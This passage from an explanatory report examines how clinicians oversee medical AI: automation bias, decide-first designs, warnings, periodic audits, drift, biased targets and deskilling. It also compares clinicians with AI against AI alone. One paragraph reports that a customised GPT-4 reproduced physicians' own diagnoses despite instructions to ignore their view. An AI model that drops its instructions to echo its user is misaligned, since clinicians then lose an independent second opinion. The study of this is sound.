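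Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a method that reduces automation bias this way. The CT tool's screen would have to distinguish "no answer" from "no flag", or radiologists would take a withheld answer as reassurance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) raises the possibility that withheld answers make users who are less confident less receptive to the advice they do get.

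### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply copy it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. They showed 199 lay people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

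Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more. In a hospital with 200 head scans a day, a 30-second wait on each would add 100 minutes a day, although radiologists could use that time to look at the images.

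Results with professionals are less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, so deciding first took no measurable extra time. But those who decided first rated the AI as less useful and changed their answers on only about 5% of the findings where it disagreed with them. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on those findings.

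For findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer at once | 96% | 62% |
| Decided first | 94% | 66% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, deciding first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, so the calculation only illustrates the trade-off.

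Professionals who decide before seeing the AI's answer sometimes still follow its advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of the 499 cases where it contradicted their first diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. No clinician in the study saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped.

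With a language model, the clinician's answer can also influence the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 US physicians, who diagnosed written cases either before or after seeing the answer of a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This happened even though the model was instructed to ignore the physician's view. A hospital can avoid the problem by sending the model only the case.

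In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they decided first, and 75% with ordinary reference sources alone. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who decided first. Among participants who followed the instructions, deciding first took 92 seconds longer per case. The researchers did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects against wrong answers.

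Deciding before seeing the AI's result is particularly difficult with a triage tool, because a radiologist who opens the top scan on the worklist can guess that the tool flagged it, even if the screen hides the flag. Deciding first also doesn't help when the radiologist and the tool miss the same bleed, because no disagreement prompts another look. Agreement may even do harm by making the radiologist more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who became more confident without changing their rating mostly gave trust in the AI as the reason.

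### Prompts and less direct advice

A system can prompt clinicians when they disagree with it, rather than changing the order. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, then saw ChatGPT's advice and could revise their answers. The groups differed in what the system told them about responsibility.

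Physicians who learned that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in the control group. Those who were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed got 71.7% right. A fourth group, who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, got 49.6% right, although the drop from the control group could be due to chance.

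The physicians who got reminders also revised their answers more often than the control group, so part of their gain may have come from following the AI when it was right. But the group with equal responsibility revised about as often and did much worse, which suggests that the reminders helped physicians make better revisions. Liu and Wu warn that repeated reminders might lose their effect, and a radiologist who rejects 90 false flags per 1,000 scans would see a great many reminders.

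Full responsibility brought no benefit, so telling clinicians they will be answerable may settle whom to blame without making them more accurate. This also matters for the argument that a clinician should judge every output because someone must answer for it.

Other attempts to make clinicians think have failed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether vaguer advice would leave physicians more room to reason. They gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommended one treatment, listed a few to consider or listed a few to avoid.

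Physicians who saw one recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Physicians without advice chose it in 47.1%, and none of the three formats differed significantly from that. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Many instead chose a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. The lists of options seem to have distracted physicians from the patient, and some were frustrated by opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

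Clinicians can make that kind of adjustment to a dose, but it is harder with a flag. A radiologist can slightly lower a tool's estimate of how large a bleed is, but cannot make a similar adjustment when the question is whether there is a bleed.

### Training, deliberate errors and protected time

AI-literacy courses teach clinicians how AI systems work and fail, and sometimes let them practise. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. After consulting the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students apparently could not tell helpful from harmful influence. Every student had the lecture, so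 the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped.

The evidence on qualified doctors has the same gap, since everyone in the first ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course. Participants in the trial of traffic-light warnings had at least ten hours of training, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The warnings still improved their scores, so training had not removed the problem. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which measures used at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand.

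Practice with deliberate AI errors might work better than a lecture, because clinicians see how a particular system goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, and a "diagnostic time-out" when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition, but it does not test either. A CT department could build such a simulation from its own audits, using bleeds that the tool missed. The simulation should also include plenty of correct outputs, or radiologists may conclude that the tool is usually wrong.

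The evidence for protected time (time a hospital reserves for checking) is indirect. Rosbach and colleagues found larger mistakes under a ten-second countdown, which suggests that hurry does some harm but doesn't show how much a department would gain from a lighter worklist. The department would have to measure whether an extra minute per flag would catch more errors.

### When two readers catch more than one

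A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each radiologist catches 70% of the bleeds that the CT tool misses. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first overlooked, and together they catch 91%. If they always overlook the same bleeds, the second adds nothing.

Of the cancers that the AI missed, breast-screening readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues found 71% when they worked without it and 39% when they used it. Two readers using the AI would together find 63% if their mistakes were independent, which is still less than one reader working without it. For findings that the AI misses, hiding its answer from one reader may therefore be more useful than adding another reader who sees it.

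Hospitals can also use the AI as one of the two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares radiologists' second readings after a first reading by either an AI system or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI. They may have been more willing to overrule software than a colleague. However, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

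The same article cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The cancer detection rate stayed about the same, but the number of cases that needed arbitration, a further judgement to settle a disagreement, rose by 38%. Some of the time saved on reading therefore went into resolving disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* also points out, for eye images, that arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not make the same error.

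Two people may also rely on each other. A radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the scan may search less carefully, and the colleague may assume that the first reading was thorough. In Liu and Wu's trial, physicians who shared responsibility equally had poor results, which fits this pattern, although the trial did not measure whether they felt less responsible. Separate, blind readings make it harder to rely on the other person's answer, but each reader still knows that someone else is reading the scan.

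A hospital can limit the time spent on second readings by choosing which scans get one. In the sampling example from the section on periodic checks, the 10% of scans that scored just below the threshold for a flag contained 60% of the missed bleeds. At 200 scans a day, a second radiologist would read 20 such scans in 40 minutes, instead of spending more than five hours on all the unflagged ones.

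### Comparing the remedies

The evidence from doctors is most direct for warnings, because researchers inserted errors and compared randomly assigned groups. Breast screening has used second reading for much longer, but the results above mostly concern who reads the images, and only partly whether readers resist wrong advice. Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice is the remedy most likely to make them reject good advice.

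| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces acceptance of wrong advice | Time cost | Risk of rejecting good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Several experiments, with little or no protection | Reading time | Low, but they can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Warnings on particular cases | One randomised trial with a higher overall score | Small for clinicians, but needs further AI systems | Unknown |
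| Deciding first | Good in lay people, weak in professionals | From nothing measurable to 92 seconds a case | High in one study of veterinary radiologists |
| Reminders at disagreement | One small trial with higher overall accuracy | A few seconds each | Probably low at first, unclear after months of use |
| AI-literacy courses | No comparison with untrained clinicians | 10 to 20 hours per person in the two ChatGPT trials | Unknown |
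| Practice with deliberate errors | Recommended, without a trial in clinicians | A training session, plus preparation | Higher if most examples are errors |
| Protected time | Indirect, from an experiment on time pressure | High, depending on the number of cases | Probably low |
| Blind second reading | Strong in principle if the readers' mistakes differ | A second reading, plus arbitration | Moderate, because a reader can overrule a correct flag |

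## Whether regular checks catch a system that no longer serves its purpose

None of those remedies makes clinicians catch every error, so hospitals also need periodic checks. Two US cases help show what these checks can find. They involved a sepsis model that performed poorly and an algorithm for allocating extra care that met its designers' specification, although the specification was wrong.

### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

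In 2018 Epic, a company that makes software for electronic patient records, released a model to predict sepsis. It scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with recorded diagnoses for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019.

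The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). In only 183 of the 843 cases it found had doctors not given timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 stays for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

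Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected that the analysis identified sepsis from billing codes alone. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis, and it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

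A simple check would have found the problem. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, so two weeks of records would have included more than 100, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about nine percentage points. The actual sensitivity was 33%. But a control chart that used the model's first months as its baseline might never have raised an alarm, because such a chart detects decline, and a model that performs poorly from the start may not decline further. The hospital has to base the limit on the performance the provider promised or the performance patients need.

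A hospital also cannot rely on another hospital's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across different validations.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. However, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

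The 60% excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients, because the new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. With those patients included, the model caught about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Many hospitals apparently don't check at all. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This is weaker evidence, since a hospital may do checks that a study doesn't mention. In November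 2026 the US nonprofit ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use, according to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who would have the authority to switch the device off.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

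Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

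The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, and the costs were also close among patients with the highest scores. An auditor would have passed the algorithm after comparing its predictions with the specification or after checking that it predicted cost equally well for both groups.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, because Black patients received less care. The algorithm learned this difference from the costs, even though it did not use race as an input. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above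 the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Case-by-case review barely raised the share of Black patients enrolled in the programme. The programme asked doctors to consider patients with moderately high scores individually, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. A doctor who judges one patient at a time cannot easily see a difference between groups. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something people monitor over many decisions.

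A periodic check could have found the fault only if it included a measure of need that was not in the specification, such as chronic conditions or blood pressure, which the hospital already had data on. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used the same case to test a method for finding biased targets. The method needed only 1,024 patients, but it compares several possible targets, so someone must first think of an alternative to cost.

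The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. But Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. He proposed that public health programmes pay for an algorithm only if independent data show that it accurately and equitably predicts what it is supposed to. He co-founded a company that offers such evaluations free of charge. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, he points out that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients had all missed the problem.

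The CT tool's designers made a similar choice when they trained it to find blood rather than urgent cases. A hospital could test that choice by listing the patients who needed emergency surgery and checking how far up the queue the tool had moved them.

### How soon systems get worse

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four got worse in that time, although nobody changed the software, the thresholds or the intended use.

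In most of them, the first sign was poorer calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the events happen. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, so patients with very high predicted risks are in less danger than the system suggests.

| System | Measure | Before launch | First six months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis risk | AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
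| Sepsis risk | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Risk estimates from CT and MRI | AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Risk estimates from CT and MRI | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A hospital that tracked only AUC, which measures how well a system ranks patients by risk, would have seen almost no change in its sepsis system for six months. But calibration had, on average, already slipped within three months of launch, so staff who escalated care when the predicted risk passed a fixed threshold would have been escalating it for a different group of patients than they intended. The imaging system lost more of its ability to rank patients, so a hospital needs to track both AUC and calibration.

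The decline was associated with missing or late inputs, such as laboratory results that weren't ready when the system made its prediction. It was associated much more weakly and less consistently with changes in patient demographics. Tracking missing inputs is useful for monitoring because staff can count them the same day, without knowing any diagnoses.

Kopanitsa measured the decline afterwards from stored records, so the results don't show how soon staff would have noticed it. The study also left out systems that people had retrained or adjusted, so it excludes cases where a hospital spotted a problem and fixed it that way. It covered only four systems in one organisation, which is too few to show how often clinical AI gets worse in general.

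### When the reference standard is wrong

All these checks depend on knowing what was really wrong with each patient, but an AI system can influence the records that are supposed to show this.

In the study by Wong and colleagues, patients counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to do both, the patient may have counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after launch. If neither the model nor the doctors detected a patient's sepsis and it went untreated, the study did not count it as a missed case.

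The same thing can happen with the CT tool if the hospital uses signed reports as its reference standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the tool flags 90 of them. The radiologists find all 90 of those bleeds but, reassured by the missing flag, report 5 of the other 10 as normal. The tool then gets worse and misses 20 bleeds out of 100. By now the radiologists trust it more, and they report 15 of those 20 as normal. This example ignores false flags for simplicity.

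| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the tool flags | 90 | 80 |
| Bleeds the tool misses | 10 | 20 |
| Misses that radiologists report as normal | 5 | 15 |
| Misses visible in the reports | 5 | 5 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity according to the reports | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 80 of 85 (94.1%) |

The tool now misses twice as many bleeds, but the reports still show five misses per 1,000 scans. The only sign of the change is that reported bleeds have dropped from 95 to 85, which could easily be due to chance. If the radiologists copied every miss, the tool would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Such rates of copying are plausible, since readers who used the AI in the breast-screening experiment by Taib and colleagues found only 39% of the cancers it had missed.

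Treatment can also make a good system look bad. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and early treatment prevents this in 30 of them. The records will show 30 correct warnings instead of 60, so the system will look half as precise as it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions. They could explain some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured, since ward teams acted on the scores. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a provider who retrains a system on such records may remove useful signals.

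A harmful system can look good because its predictions help bring about the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still have a good AUC after launch. For example, a model might predict that certain patients with brain bleeds will die even if surgeons operate. If surgeons therefore stop operating on them, more of them will die and the model will seem to have been right. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare how similar patients fare with and without the model.

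This problem mostly doesn't affect the CT tool when the hospital checks only whether a scan shows blood, because later treatment doesn't change the existing scan. It does affect the tool if the hospital judges it by deaths or operations.

True outcomes may also arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could usually confirm a transfer to intensive care within one to three days, but the specialist diagnoses took two to eight weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary", such as survival after five days for a system that predicts survival after 30. This gives earlier warning, but the earlier outcome is a convenient substitute, as cost was, so the hospital should still check the outcome it cares about once it is known.

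### When the reviewers lose their skill

Blind re-reading prevents reviewers from copying the tool's errors, but it works only if they can still read scans well without AI. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose such skills is a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. In colonoscopy, AI systems mark possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

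That is a relative fall of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some or all of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

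| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Six endoscopists did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same. The trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

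Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI, which suggests a habit of searching less widely.

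AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had used AI in their initial training later performed better colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

A senior radiologist who audits the CT tool is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, because she uses AI in her daily work and puts it aside only for the audit. Radiologists may not lose as much skill as endoscopists, but a similar loss would distort the audit. Suppose the tool missed 20 bleeds in the audit sample, and she would once have found 18 of them. If her detection rate fell by a fifth, she would find about 14. The hospital would count four fewer misses and might conclude that the tool had improved.

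The hospital can guard against this by testing its reviewers on the fixed set of scans it uses to test software updates. If an expert panel agreed on the answers before the department adopted AI, a fall in a reviewer's score would show that the reviewer had changed. The hospital should not show reviewers the same scans too often, because they may remember the difficult ones. It can also use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original scan, such as a later scan or what surgeons found. Regular reading without AI might help reviewers keep their skills, although the colonoscopy studies did not test this.

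### Which departures the checks catch

Periodic checks are best at catching software updates that change a system's recommendations. The hospital can rerun its fixed collection of scans after an update. It can also run both versions on current patients, as the four health systems did when they kept Epic's original model calculating scores in the background after the new one took over. The main weakness is that the provider may not announce an update.

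Drift is harder to catch. Regular checks can reveal it if the hospital tracks calibration as well as ranking and uses a reference standard that doesn't depend on the AI. Even then, the hospital may have to wait weeks for outcomes and months for enough errors to detect it. Missing inputs can give an earlier warning, but they don't show whether patients are getting worse recommendations.

Accuracy checks usually miss use outside the intended purpose, so the hospital has to look at what clinicians do with the output. For instance, if radiologists treat unflagged scans as normal, the hospital's logs may show that they spend less and less time on those scans. The hospital should also ask the radiologists how they use the tool.

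A system whose **target doesn't match its purpose** can pass every check against its specification. The care-management algorithm would have passed every month, and more frequent checks or larger samples would only have confirmed that it predicted cost. A hospital doesn't need to look for this fault every month, because the target stays the same until someone changes it. It should compare the system's output with several measures of what patients need before buying the system, and again whenever it uses the system for a new purpose.

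## Whether a clinician with AI decides better than the AI alone

A hospital that regularly checks its AI systems may find that one of them performs better without a clinician reviewing its output. Some people conclude that requiring clinicians to review every case then harms patients, because clinicians sometimes replace the system's right answer with a wrong one. Review also takes time that clinicians could spend on other work.

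The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They think language models already outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing certain chronic diseases (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have money at stake: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

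According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Under that exception, a radiologist would still work with the CT tool for now. The American Medical Association rejects the argument for the other tasks too. Its chief executive told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

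### Why review is harder to justify for a better system

Part of the argument is arithmetic. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it is more and more likely to be making a mistake. Suppose a system is wrong on a proportion *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, but also overrules a share *r* of its right answers. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

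*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

If a reviewer catches half of an AI system's errors and the system is wrong on 10% of cases, review helps as long as the reviewer overrules fewer than about one in 18 of the system's right answers. The limit falls to one in 198 if the system is wrong on 1% of cases. At 0.1% it is about one in 2,000, and few people are that consistent on difficult cases.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious. A radiologist who delays twenty correct AI flags by a few minutes but finds one bleed the AI missed has probably done more good than harm.

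Review may also save less time than hospitals hope. In the pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, physicians at Kyoto University Hospital either edited discharge summaries drafted by a language model or wrote them from scratch. Editing was about a minute faster per summary, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Trials that compared doctors, AI and both together

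*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of this debate. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary reference sources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the cases. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

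"Alone" is a little misleading, because the researchers had carefully developed the model's instructions. The physicians wrote their own instructions, and only 8 of the 50 used language models weekly.

Everett and colleagues, whose trial is described in the section on remedies, used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, but their version of GPT-4 compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the physicians who used it. Much of the gap in the earlier trial may therefore have arisen because physicians were given a chatbot without a sensible way to use it.

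With a newer model, the AI alone again did better than clinicians using it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for difficult written cases. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The clinicians did worse than GPT-5 because they rejected correct suggestions. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. Just one of their 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

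The trial gave the clinicians without AI no other resources, which probably exaggerates the AI's benefit. This limitation doesn't explain why so many clinicians rejected a correct answer.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. According to Medical Economics, combining them helped where people had been better than the AI and hurt where the AI had been better.

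There is little pooled evidence on clinicians working with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, only two of which could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model helped. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always do better than the AI by itself.

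In some studies, people using AI have done better than the AI alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 German medical students three written cases. Students with ChatGPT-4o chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model alone and 32.4% for students without it.

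| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4, average score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5, right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Roemer and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o, right first diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

The students outperformed the model overall only because of one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually diagnosed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Going by the published percentages, the model was right in 6 of 34 attempts on this case, and the students who used it were right in 18 of 34. On the other two cases, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. Even on the arthritis case, the students would have done better without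 the model, since 25 of the 34 had the right diagnosis before they consulted it. Two of the students who kept their answer had asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease.

### When two judgements are better than one

A clinician can improve on a more accurate AI only if the clinician is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, and can recognize those cases. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a clinician on 80, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72 cases, only the AI on 18, only the clinician on 8, and neither on 2. They disagree on 26 cases. The pair beats the AI alone only if the clinician settles more than 18 of those 26 cases (69%) correctly.

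Cabitza and colleagues combined six studies and found that medical professionals kept their own first answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. If the clinician here did so at the same rate, whether or not that answer was right, the pair would get about 83 cases right. That is more than the clinician alone and fewer than the tool alone, the same pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

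Shared mistakes make it harder for the pair to beat the tool. If the clinician and the tool are both wrong on 8 cases instead of 2, there are only 2 cases where the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. The pair must then settle more than 12 of 14 disagreements correctly to do better than the tool alone, and even perfect judgement would gain only 2 cases. A radiologist who overlooks the same thin bleeds as the CT tool can add little on those scans.

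Clinicians have more to add when they know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient had brain surgery last week. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists, varying whether they saw the patient's history and an AI's predictions. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

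Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes "discount valid AI findings". He calls the second habit automation neglect.

### Letting the system handle the clear cases

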